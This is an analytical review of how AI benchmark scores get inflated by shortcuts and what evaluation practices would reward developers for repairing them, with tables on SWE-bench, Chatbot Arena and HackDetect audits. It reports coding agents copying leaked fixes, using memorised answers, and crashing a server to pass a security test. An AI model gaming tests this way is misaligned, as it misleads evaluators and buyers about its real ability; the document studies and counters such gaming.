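The proof also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes voters correctly, but that model is least accurate for closely related chatbots. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that contests between versions of the same chatbot were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. A predicted 70% win rate would really be about 76%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so it may matter little for the proposal, but nobody has tested the two together. Having developers rank their own models also doesn't prevent manipulation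 with copies of other developers' models, which *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) showed can shift the rankings too.

The largest gap is private testing, which Hays and colleagues leave out of their analysis. A developer that tests 27 variants privately and releases one has only one model to rank, so the system has nothing to correct. The system would help only if every private test counted as a submission, and Arena's rules still let developers keep those results private.

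## What tips the decision: a comparison of the cases

| Case | Who found the shortcut | Who could repair it | Whose score fell | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telltale words in SNLI and MultiNLI | Academics, including a maker of both datasets | The maintainers | Nobody's on the main test | Researchers published harder subsets, and the original tests stayed in use |
| Word overlap in MultiNLI | Academics | Model developers, by retraining | The retrained models', usually by about a point | Researchers tried several repairs, and the test stayed the same |
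| Common answers in visual question answering | The maintainers and other academics | The maintainers | Every model's | The maintainers rebuilt the test and moved their contest to it |
| Hospital signs and chest drains in X-rays | Academics | Dataset owners and model developers | Nobody's official score | Outsiders added labels and tried new training methods |
| Ink and scale bars in pictures of moles | Researchers who tested the product | FotoFinder | Nobody's official score | The manual tells doctors not to use the score near markings |
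| Doctors' orders in the sepsis alarm | University of Michigan researchers | Epic | Epic's, in outside tests | Epic overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it locally |
| Fixes left in SWE-bench's project history | Researchers at Meta | The SWE-bench team | IQuestLab's, by 5.2 points | The team repaired the environment, and IQuestLab replaced its score |
| Fixes within reach in Cursor's tests | Cursor | Cursor, for its own tests | Composer's, by 20.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.8's, by 14.1 | Cursor published both sets of scores |
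| Memorised answers in SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | Nobody, without new tasks | Nobody's | OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark |
| Copied fixes in SWE-Bench Pro | Scale AI and outsiders | Scale AI | Models that had copied, though other repairs raised scores | Scale released a repaired version, and Artificial Analysis dropped the test |
| Answer style on Chatbot Arena | The operator | The operator | Models with long, heavily formatted answers | The operator adjusted every model's score |
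| Private testing on Chatbot Arena | Researchers, mostly at Cohere | The operator | Nobody's directly | The operator added a "preliminary" label but still allows private tests |

Maintainers made the repairs that changed whole leaderboards. The visual question answering team, Scale AI and Arena's operator had no ranking of their own to protect, and each changed the test for all competitors. IQuestLab and Cursor are the only developers in the table that published a lower benchmark score for their own model. Both did so by rerunning the benchmark in a safer harness, which costs much less than training a new model.

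The amount of work a fix requires seems to explain more about developers' decisions than how much the shortcut inflates scores. The inflation may have been larger for SNLI than for the first visual question answering test, but only the visual question answering test could be repaired without new writing.

### A rule of thumb

The following rule is only an aid to thought, since nobody has measured its terms for any of these cases. A repair pays for a developer when

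G + p × E > L + C

- *G* is the gain in real use, meaning what the developer earns because the repaired model works better for its users. It is zero if the repair changes only the test.
- *p* × *E* is the expected cost of exposure. It is the chance that somebody else reveals the shortcut, multiplied by the damage to the developer if they do.
- *L* is the value of the lost points in sales, funding or prestige.
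- *C* is the cost of the work, such as new data, computing, testing and, for some medical products, a new submission to the regulator.

In an example with invented figures, a developer's model scores 81% with a cue and would score 65% after a repair. The only serious rival's model scores 78% with the same cue and would score 62% after a similar repair. First place is worth $4 million more than second. The repair would cost the developer $500,000 and bring in $2 million from more satisfied users. There is a 20% chance that somebody will expose the shortcut, and exposure would cost the developer $5 million.

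The left side of the rule is 2 + 0.2 × 5 = $3 million. The right side depends on the rival:

- If the rival repairs its model too, the developer stays first with 65% against 62%. The lost points cost nothing, the right side is $0.5 million, and the repair pays.
- If the rival keeps the cue, the developer falls to second with 65% against 78%. The right side is now 4 + 0.5 = $4.5 million, and the repair does not pay.

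When a rival keeps the cue, the developer should repair its model only if the chance of exposure is above 50%, because 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5.

If the same dollar figures apply to both companies, they also have trouble settling on any pair of choices. When both keep the cue, the rival is second whether or not it repairs its model, so it may as well repair it and collect the other benefits. The developer can then repair too and stay first. But once both have repaired, the rival can take first place by going back to its old version. The developer can regain first place by doing the same, which leaves both companies with the cue again.

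A maintainer can break this cycle by blocking the cue for everyone, because a repaired model would then outscore its old version.

The rule counts a benefit to users only if some of it reaches the developer. A sepsis alarm that warned doctors earlier would mainly help patients, and Epic would profit only if hospitals chose the product because of the improvement. Benchmark scores alone don't show whether that happens. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of competing AI companies and their customers, therefore tracks the difference between a benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. Outside a simulation, a developer would have to estimate that satisfaction from surveys, complaints or lost customers.

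The rule can also explain almost any decision after the fact. Cursor seems to have acted against its interests by publishing a lower score for Composer if the lost points were valuable. But it may have gained credibility or helped promote its own benchmark, and Composer had no lead over Claude Opus 4.8 to lose. We can't use the rule to determine which of these mattered. To test the rule, someone would have to estimate its terms before the developer decided.

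### Formal models of leaderboard competition

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) found a similar instability in a more general game. Each developer has a model with some true ability and can raise the model's score by training it for the benchmark's particular kind of task. Benchmark rules often don't forbid this kind of training, which is different from training on the test questions. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the extra training.

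The analysis rests on several assumptions. A more able model scores higher after the same amount of training. Each additional unit of training raises a model's score by less than the one before and costs at least as much. Catching up does not get easier for a weaker model as the target score rises. The developers know how good one another's models are, but the benchmark's designer does not.

The main result concerns the effort *e* that the model in place *r* needs to just overtake the model above it. If *c* is the cost of that effort and *R* the reward for each place, the competition has a stable outcome only when, for every place below the first,

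c(e) ≥ R(r − 1) − R(r)

An outcome is stable if no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. If overtaking a competitor isn't profitable for any developer, nobody trains for the benchmark and the ranking matches the models' true abilities. If overtaking is profitable for even one developer, no outcome is stable.

Chen and colleagues first show that any stable ranking must follow true ability. The weakest model is therefore last, and its developer would save money by doing no extra training. The next developer up can then stay ahead without training either, and the same reasoning applies all the way to the top. So the only possible stable outcome is one where nobody trains for the benchmark, and that outcome is not stable either if one developer can profitably overtake another.

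Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no stable outcome. This conclusion goes further than the proof, because it depends on how much extra training a model needs to overtake another. Their evidence comes from five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable language models, on Winogrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Eighteen extra training steps, with eight examples each, were enough to change the ranking. If the designer first gave every model 3,000 steps of the same training, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 more. The second figure is much less certain than the first, because it comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps in their plots.

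The game supports the part of the rule about rivals, but it leaves out exposure and any benefit to users, both of which favour repair. It also assumes that developers must spend resources to gain extra points. A developer whose model already uses a shortcut can keep those points by doing nothing and must spend resources to remove them. Developers may therefore be even more tempted to keep an existing shortcut than to train for the test.

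The reward for each place determines who is tempted to keep the shortcut. If only first place matters, a developer in 30th place has little to lose from a repair. If the top ten all get the same reward, the temptation is greatest around tenth place. Chen and colleagues also expect more trouble on tests where the models' scores are close together because nearly all do well or nearly all do badly.

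Scores do seem to be getting closer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that divide their investment among abilities such as coding and mathematics. Each developer tries to maximise its average chance of beating another model, minus its costs. The paper proves that developers that are behind in an ability catch up under certain conditions, most importantly that returns to investment diminish and that a developer with a larger gap has more room to improve.

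In Chatbot Arena ratings for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026, a developer's next release improved by about 4.8 points more for every 10 points the developer was further behind in a category. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

Closer scores make a repair riskier for a leader. A leader that lost 20 points would fall to second place if the top ten models were evenly spaced over 100 points, but to fourth if they were evenly spaced over 47.

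But losing a place may also matter less than it used to. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, usage also spread out, with the effective number of developers sharing it rising 2.7 times. If customers think several models near the top are good enough, a developer can probably lose a few places without losing many customers.

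OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and these correlations do not show that leaderboards caused any of the changes. The theory assumes that developers invest in real abilities, so it does not directly cover shortcuts. Its conclusions also depend on the payoff it assumes. In the game by Chen and colleagues, a developer that gives up points loses nothing until another model passes it, but a developer that cares about its average chance of winning loses a little with each point.

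The value of a lost point also depends on how a leaderboard combines its tests. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training would give the model a perfect score on those tasks and leave its other scores unchanged. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard ranked models by average score, and 22 if it ranked them by the share of models they matched or beat, averaged across tasks.

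Assuming perfect scores exaggerates how easy manipulation is, but the comparison is still useful. When models are ranked by average score, large gains on a few tasks can put a model first, and a developer that removes the shortcuts behind those gains could lose first place. It is harder to reach first place this way when models are ranked by win rate, so fewer developers are likely to owe their position to shortcuts in a few tasks.

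Developers can also try to change the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models companies that work to steer a benchmark towards tasks they are good at, and finds that this benefits them more as the stakes rise. Auditing a benchmark only for flaws that lower one's own score could have a similar effect, even if every reported flaw is real.

### What practitioners say

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks in research, product development and policy. The interviews give some idea of how much losing benchmark points matters inside an organisation.

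Researchers can have a strong reason to avoid a lower score. One team leader said an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. A researcher whose repaired model lost a point on MultiNLI would therefore have had trouble presenting it as an ordinary improvement. The repairs to BERT could be published because the papers were about the shortcut.

People who worked on products gave benchmarks less weight. One software developer had never seen anyone make a critical launch decision because of one, and a venture capitalist compared public benchmarking to propaganda. These answers suggest that *L* is sometimes smaller than a leaderboard race makes it seem, at least when a company chooses a model for its own use. A company that sells models may still want a high score to advertise.

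Low scores influenced teams more than high ones did. A drop could lead a team to look for a mistake, undo a change or, in one research engineer's experience, end a project. A team that removes a shortcut and sees the score fall may therefore think it has broken the model and put the shortcut back without recognising it as one.

The interviews covered benchmark use in general, so they cannot show what people do when they know a high score is undeserved. Hardy and colleagues also warn that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. Most interviewees were men, and relatively few had decided against using benchmarks.

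Maintainers have different reasons for not acting. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which test for problems such as bias or harmful advice. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

The main reasons for not updating benchmarks were a lack of time, money and incentives. One interviewee had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost motivation because he couldn't tell whether anybody was using it. Another needed new data about mental health, which was hard to get. The one who did make updates assumed that models would soon learn any published question, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset.

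Li and colleagues excluded contamination from their interviews because they wanted to discuss how the meaning of a concept such as hate speech changes over time. The interviewees brought up leaked test data anyway, and it seemed to worry them more. This suggests that maintainers can know about a cause of inflated scores and still do nothing. But interviews with five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, cannot show how common this is. The interviewees' reasons for not updating a benchmark in general may also differ from their reasons for leaving a particular shortcut in place.

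Some shortcuts go unfixed because nobody looks for them. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, gave 18 practitioners a hypothetical image-recognition model and asked them to decide whether to deploy it or fix its failures. All had at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. They had no standard procedure and overlooked some types of failure, and most did not know the research on finding faults in such models.

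The study by Balayn and colleagues makes ignorance a plausible explanation for some unrepaired shortcuts in computer vision. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because no participant stood to lose sales or a place on a leaderboard. It also predates the widespread use of coding agents, and a copied bug fix can be much easier to recognise than a misleading pattern in thousands of pictures.

### The decisions that leave no record

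None of these interview studies followed a developer who had found a shortcut in a real product and was deciding whether to remove it. The documented cases don't fill this gap, because a developer who finds a shortcut and leaves it in place has no reason to publish anything. The documented cases therefore make disclosure look more common than it is.

The effect could be large. The real figures are unknown, but suppose developers find 100 shortcuts, disclose 30 and keep quiet about 70. If outsiders later discover seven of the 70, the public record will contain 37 cases, and the developer will have disclosed the shortcut in 30 of them, or 81%, even though the true disclosure rate is 30%.

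The table also leaves out repairs that were never reported. A team may notice during development that its model relies on a cue and fix the problem before release without mentioning it. Because unreported repairs and unreported decisions to do nothing are both missing, we can use the table to see how developers can respond to a shortcut, but not to estimate how often they repair one.

The known cases are also skewed towards shortcuts that outsiders can check. Anybody could download and test IQuestLab's model, and the chest X-ray researchers could work with public images. Gordienko and colleagues note that it is hard to verify how much developers have trained on benchmark data, because the training data of the leading closed models is secret. When an outsider finds a shortcut, the discovery usually doesn't show whether the developer already knew about it. For FotoFinder's classifier, for example,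 there is no evidence either way.

Choosing an audit's subjects in advance avoids part of this bias. Dreadnode tested 22 models on the same hacking puzzles, so a model's inclusion did not depend on its developer admitting a problem. This gives a better estimate of how often models cheat on those puzzles, but it doesn't show which developers knew about the cheating before they published their scores.

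An unrepaired shortcut doesn't prove bad faith either, because the developer may doubt that the cue is a shortcut. Portable scanners really are used more often on very ill patients, negation can turn one statement into a contradiction of another, and programmers do look up existing fixes. A developer who thinks the cue will also be present when people use the model will expect little gain from removing it.

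The developer may also lack data, such as labels showing which patients in the NIH's X-rays had a chest drain. Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible, such as when researchers combine X-rays from several collections. The makers of each collection may not have known how others were using it, and the researchers who combined them had no control over the originals. An academic benchmark can also lose its maintainer when a project ends or its authors change jobs.

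Outsiders can rarely tell these reasons from self-interest in a single case, but they can compare how the same organisation treats flaws that raise its score and flaws that lower it. If a developer fixes only the flaws that lower its score, a general lack of staff or money does not explain the difference well. This comparison is fair only if the two kinds of flaw are about equally difficult to fix. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, unfair descriptions, which lower scores, were easier to fix than weak tests, which raise them.

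## Evaluation practices that would reward an honest repair

A developer that repairs a shortcut when its rivals don't loses points that they keep, and if it does nothing, outsiders may never notice the shortcut. Evaluators can change both conditions. Most of the practices that would do so already exist somewhere, but nobody has measured whether they lead developers to repair more shortcuts, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

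### Re-scoring every entry

When a maintainer closes a shortcut and reruns every entry, no developer loses points alone. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has bugs from projects in several programming languages, show how this changes a ranking. Jain lists 18 entries with their scores in Cursor's standard harness and in the strict one that blocks lookups. Many entries repeat a model with a different amount of reasoning, from "low" to "max". The table gives nine of the 18 entries, with scores in percent and ranks out of 18.

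| Entry | Standard score | Rank | Strict score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 1 | 82.03 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.86 | 2 | 80.67 | 2 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 3 | 80.47 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 (xhigh) | 83.74 | 4 | 78.60 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09 | 5 | 79.26 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51 | 8 | 74.36 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 9 | 71.60 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 10 | 75.20 | 11 |
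| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 15 | 76.06 | 8 |

If Anthropic corrected only the score of Opus 4.8 (max), to 82.03%, that entry would fall from first to fifth, behind four uncorrected scores. It would stay first if a maintainer corrected every score.

Those four entries also belong to Anthropic, though. If the company corrected all 12 of its entries and nobody else corrected theirs, it would still hold the top four places. Its lead over the best competing model would shrink from 12.0 points to 2.9, and re-scoring everyone's entries would raise it to 6.8.

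Cursor is in a worse position, because Composer 2.5 drops from ninth to last whether Cursor corrects that score alone or a maintainer corrects them all. It would trail the next entry by 3.7 points in the first case and 1.0 in the second. Re-scoring every entry protects a developer when its rivals gained as much from the shortcut as it did, but only two other entries gained more than Composer.

Re-scoring would help OpenAI, whose best entry overtakes Cursor's. It would also help the older Opus 4.6, which gained almost nothing from the leak and climbs from 15th to eighth at its highest setting. Cursor would have the most reason to resist. Anthropic would have some reason too, because its lead over OpenAI falls from 12.2 points to 6.8, though it stays first. A maintainer can ignore such objections unless it depends on the developers for money or access, as Scale AI does.

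A maintainer can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. The visual question answering contest avoided this problem by having every team submit again. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the SWE-bench team also hosts logs of leaderboard submissions, which let outsiders check how much the leaked project history had affected the results. But like Cursor's audit, the logs show only how often agents copied a fix, not what they would have scored without copying.

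### Publishing two scores

A leaderboard could also list each model's score without the shortcut cue beside its reported score, much as some researchers report worst-group accuracy beside the average. If a repaired model scored 65% with or without the cue, and a rival scored 81% with it and 60% without it, readers could see that the rival's lead depends on the cue.

Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, an audit that helps find such gaps in agent evaluations. A language model reads the record of a run and looks for evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. A run does not count if the agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it in its answer. The researchers could measure the inflation gap in the five cases where they had a comparable score without the shortcut. The table gives each gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

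| Test | What earned the credit | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | An empty submission that the grader accepted | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the grading | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback that the agent received during the task | 0.835 |
| A test of finding causes in data | The order in which the test listed the variables | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Solutions copied from the source papers | 0.447 |

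In the test about causes, the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. The submitted code looked like an ordinary solution, so someone reading only the code would probably have missed the shortcut.

These five gaps show how much a shortcut can add in a bad case, but they are weak evidence about a typical leaderboard. The largest gap across all of SWE-bench Multilingual was 9.1 points out of 100. The Frontier Science figure is the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and other runs, which averaged 0.403. A rerun with the papers blocked would give a more certain figure, because an agent that found the paper may also have been more persistent in other ways.

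In 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, HackDetect caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from the source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which it had worked out the answer. Across 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, HackDetect found misleading credit in 67% of the successful Frontier Science runs but in none of the runs from five test sets. Four of those five were internal test suites, which may well leak less.

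Developers tend to leave out a second score if they can, as they did with SuperGLUE's bias test. A leaderboard could prevent this by requiring a score measured with the shortcut blocked and ranking models by it. The maintainer would also have to specify how to block the shortcut, because developers who chose their own method could pick one that blocked very little.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on making slow programs run faster. When an audit finds that a speedup came from a shortcut, the researchers discard it, test the agent again under stricter rules, and publish only the clean result. This seems fairer than counting the attempt as a failure, because the agent still gets credit for what it can do honestly.

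If an entrant has no valid result left for a task, that entry stays blank, and the entrant's average speedup covers only its valid tasks. The combination of model and agent software with the highest average, 9.9 times faster, had valid results on only 10 of the 12 tasks and was not the fastest on any task. Because a blank could raise an entrant's average, a maintainer that uses this method should compare averages only over tasks where every entrant has a valid result.

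Cui and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a shortcut, since tuning a program to the data it will process can be good engineering. They suggest replacing the hidden test data with equivalent data and treating the improvement as real if the program is still about as fast.

### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people had reviewed the benchmark, what they had removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainer had done about leaks and how much uncertainty remained. The record would also include a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

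Developers already publish a little information about why their scores may be too high. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note to the SWE-Bench Pro score saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it mentioned that its checks had flagged some of the problems in three SWE-bench tests. Both companies still reported the scores, but neither said how inflated they might be.

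Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings without its verdict on each task when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro. With those verdicts, anyone who had a model's result for each task could have recalculated the model's score without the broken tasks, which would have been much cheaper than running the model again.

The rule would also cover companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it had checked the tasks. Ganhotra wants buyers to be able to judge such numbers because a survey of 100 chief information officers found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

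An audit trail works mainly by making exposure more likely. In the hypothetical example of a developer whose rival keeps the shortcut, fixing it was worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was above 50%, but the chance was 20%. Publishing logs might raise the chance enough for an agent that copies answers from the web, because the copying appears in the log. It would help much less with a chest X-ray model, which leaves no written record of which part of the image it used.

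Evaluation records can also reveal honest differences in how people run a test. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had not. It discovered this by reading their published transcripts, since the correct setup was unclear from the benchmark's documentation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now recommends that evaluators keep full logs, including those of any AI judge, and record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code.

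Somebody then has to read the logs, and there are usually too many for people to read alone. NIST describes what worked when CAISI used AI reviewers:

- It started with reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the flags, and refined the instructions.
- It gave the reviewers each task's intended solution, which made them better at recognising unintended ones.
- It combined the verdicts of several models, because a single reviewer sometimes made mistakes.

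Published logs can reveal trade secrets, and published solutions can end up in the next model's training data. NIST suggests sharing the logs for a representative sample of tasks and giving out solution files only on request. The maintainer should choose the sample at random, because a developer could leave out embarrassing runs.

### Closed testing by a third party

A developer that runs its own tests chooses the conditions, whereas an independent tester can use one harness for every model and keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST announced such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on unreleased data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will begin with models that handle both pictures and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). The programme is too new to show whether blind testing changes what developers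 do.

Keeping test questions secret does not stop agents from exploiting the test environment. Scale AI therefore cut off the network for the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, and CAISI now runs its own coding tests fully offline. In its cybersecurity tests, CAISI lets agents install software packages and visit approved websites, because it has seen them use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

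CAISI also rewrote its rules. In one cybersecurity test, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server. Hamin and Edelman report that in 4.8% of the logs, an agent had passed by flooding the server until it crashed. Under the new instructions, this counts as a failure, and agents may download the program's source code. The old rules had seemed to forbid downloading it, though a human researcher would normally do so, and a rule that is too strict can make an honest score too low.

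Keeping a test secret protects it but also makes its faults harder to find. OpenAI and Datacurve were able to find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were public. A private test with equally bad tasks might stay in use for years, so the tester should let a second organisation inspect a sample.

A developer could also have several models tested in secret and publish only the best result, as on Chatbot Arena. The tester can stop this by requiring developers to agree, before testing starts, to let it publish every score. Large companies might then refuse to take part, unless buyers treated a missing score as a bad sign.

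### Version numbers and rules for retirement

Version numbers mark a repair, but they don't help a maintainer decide when to repair or withdraw a test. The need to decide can arise quickly. Ganhotra notes that the top score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A company that decides at that point will know which decision helps its own models.

A maintainer could avoid suspicion by publishing the criteria before any scores exist. Official advice gives little help with the details. For example, the International Network tells evaluators to check whether a benchmark is "saturated" (no longer separates the best models) but sets no threshold.

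Cursor's table shows why the criterion for suspending a ranking matters. If a maintainer had promised to suspend its ranking when a rerun with the shortcut blocked changed any of the top three places, Cursor's rerun would not have triggered the rule, although Composer fell nine places. Five of the 18 entries would have triggered a rule to act when any entry's gap was above five points. The first rule would suit buyers who only want the best model, but most buyers also consider cheaper ones, so the second seems better.

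The criteria should also cover faults that lower scores, for example by limiting the share of broken tasks. Otherwise, a developer that was losing on a test could call for its retirement whenever it found some unfair tasks, while its rivals could defend the test because they were winning.

A rule is useful only if somebody checks whether the test still meets it. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or grading. New agents appear nearly every month, so most maintainers could audit only a sample of runs each time.

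### Rewards for reporting shortcuts

Software companies pay outsiders who report security holes, and a benchmark's maintainer could likewise pay for reports of shortcuts. There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. Academics and rival companies have found many shortcuts without bounties, so bounties would mainly attract people who now have no reason to look.

A bounty would probably not persuade many developers to report their own shortcuts. In the invented example, first place was worth $4 million more than second, and no academic maintainer could offer a bounty that large. But the developer would also have to consider that outsiders might find the shortcut. If bounties raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 60%, the benefits of a repair would be 2 + 0.6 × 5 = $5 million, more than the $4.5 million it would cost while the rival kept the cue.

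If the maintainer paid for every report of a suspicious run, it would receive many worthless ones, so it would need a standard of evidence. The evidence that HackDetect looks for would make a good standard, with a larger reward if the reporter also reran the test with the shortcut blocked and measured the difference in score. People who helped build the benchmark should not be eligible, since they could plant a shortcut and then collect the reward for reporting it.

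A developer that reports a shortcut in its own model needs protection in the rankings more than it needs money. The benchmark's maintainer could keep the report private for a few weeks while re-scoring every entry, then publish all the new scores together and credit the developer. The developer would then not spend those weeks ranked below rivals that had used the same shortcut. But if the maintainer never re-scored the entries, keeping the report private would only help hide the problem, so the delay should have a fixed limit.

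### Official guidance

None of the American guidance on benchmark cheating is binding. Hamin and Edelman call CAISI's recommendations "preliminary suggested practices": reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing on what agents may use in each benchmark. CAISI's broader draft on benchmark evaluations is also voluntary. NIST warns that cheating may become a larger threat as models get better at finding new ways to do it.

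By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. With two security agencies, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers agents that act without authorisation during training or testing. Its ten practices are also voluntary, and they address containing an agent and reporting what it did, but not correcting a benchmark score.

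The International Network's advice has a similar status. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the first best-practice document from the group, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The advice is for third-party evaluators, so it does not cover what developers should publish about their own models.

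European rules come closer to an obligation. The International Network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. These requirements apply only to evaluations of serious risks, so a company can still advertise an inflated coding score without breaking them.

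Voluntary guidance can still influence developers if buyers insist on it. A government department or a large company could refuse to consider any score that came without logs and a description of the harness. The developer whose scores were least inflated would then have a reason to support the rule.

### Does admitting an error pay?

All of these practices would work better if customers trusted a company more after it corrected itself. There are no good studies of this for AI developers, but there are several for scientists.

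In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied how scientists' citations change after a journal retracts one of their papers. The scientists had reported the problem themselves in 312 of 1,423 cases. The researchers compared each affected paper with others that had previously gained citations at the same rate.

When a scientist's paper was withdrawn after somebody else reported a problem, each of the scientist's earlier papers received 6.9% fewer citations a year on average, and 12.5% fewer after five years or more. When the scientist had reported the problem, the earlier papers had no measurable loss. The withdrawn paper lost more than 80% of its citations in both cases. In *Self-correction in science* (2022), citations to withdrawn papers fell by more than half.

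The average withdrawn paper lost 2.88 citations a year. When a scientist had not self-reported, their earlier papers together lost another 2.36. Self-reporting therefore seems to have avoided almost half of the total loss.

This result may overstate the benefit of honesty, because scientists are probably more willing to report innocent mistakes than fraud. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reported errors may have been less harmful or easier to explain. Readers may have been reacting to the kind of error rather than to who reported it.

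The kind of error affects the penalty. In *The career effects of scandal*, Azoulay and colleagues (2017) found that eminent scientists suffered more than less distinguished ones after a retraction, but only in cases of fraud or misconduct. They found no evidence of a difference between the two groups for honest mistakes, though such mistakes may still have harmed both.

An experiment can separate the effect of admitting an error from the effect of the error itself. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce either their own finding or a colleague's. The scientist in the story either admitted that they were probably wrong or insisted that the effect was real. Participants then rated the damage to that scientist's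 reputation from 1 to 5, where higher is worse.

Participants judged colleagues who admitted the error less harshly (an average rating of 2.09) than those who did not (2.38), a modest but statistically significant difference. They also expected others to judge them more harshly (2.87) than they said they would judge a colleague (2.24). Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the damage to their reputations.

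That conclusion is weaker than the result about admitting errors because it compares how people expect others to react with how they say they would react themselves, and they may have described themselves as kinder than they are. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) cites other research suggesting that the fears may be well founded.

A company's corrected score corresponds to the withdrawn paper, and its other claims to the scientist's earlier work. If the comparison holds, Cursor should expect to lose most of the value of Composer's 74.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, but readers should trust its other figures no less than before. A developer that publishes several scores with every release has many other figures to protect.

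Companies can probably expect a smaller reward, however. Scientists read one another's work closely and share a norm of correcting mistakes, while many customers will see only the lower number. A correction can also immediately lose a company sales to a rival, a risk scientists don't usually face. And a company that trained its model may find it hard to convince people that the shortcut was an honest mistake, particularly if it had advertised the score widely. IQuestLab had an easier case because the leak was in somebody else's benchmark.

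The studies therefore give a developer much more reason to report a shortcut that others are likely to find anyway than one that would otherwise stay hidden, since even the scientists who came forward lost most of the citations to the paper they corrected. Re-scoring would reduce a company's loss because its rivals would lose points too, whereas a retraction doesn't affect a scientist's competitors in this way.

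### When the clean test becomes the target

Developers will try to score well on a clean test just as they did on the old one. Under Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on AI testing applies the law to benchmarks. On one test designed to defeat a shortcut, methods for visual question answering raised their scores by reversing the usual answers. Shao and colleagues add that a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed, even in an unchanged test.

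A fixed, public test is the easiest kind to target, but its maintainer can make this harder by replacing the questions regularly. LiveCodeBench, for example, sorts its programming problems by date, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training ended. New questions do not remove a flaw in the harness, though. If a generator always lists causes before effects, it will still do so in every new version of the test.

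Publishing two scores gives developers a new target, which is to close the gap between them. A developer can do this by training its model not to look up answers, which is the intended effect. It can also train the model on the answers so that looking them up is unnecessary, in which case both scores would be equally high and misleading. A small gap is good evidence of an honest repair only if the questions are too new or too secret for the model to have memorised the answers.

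A test that stays clean for only a year is still useful during that year, because a developer that repairs its model does not have to compete with models that still use the old shortcut. But the maintainer has to keep paying for new questions and audits for as long as people use the scores. If it can no longer afford them, it should at least print the date of the last audit beside the ranking, so that readers know how long developers have had to find another shortcut.
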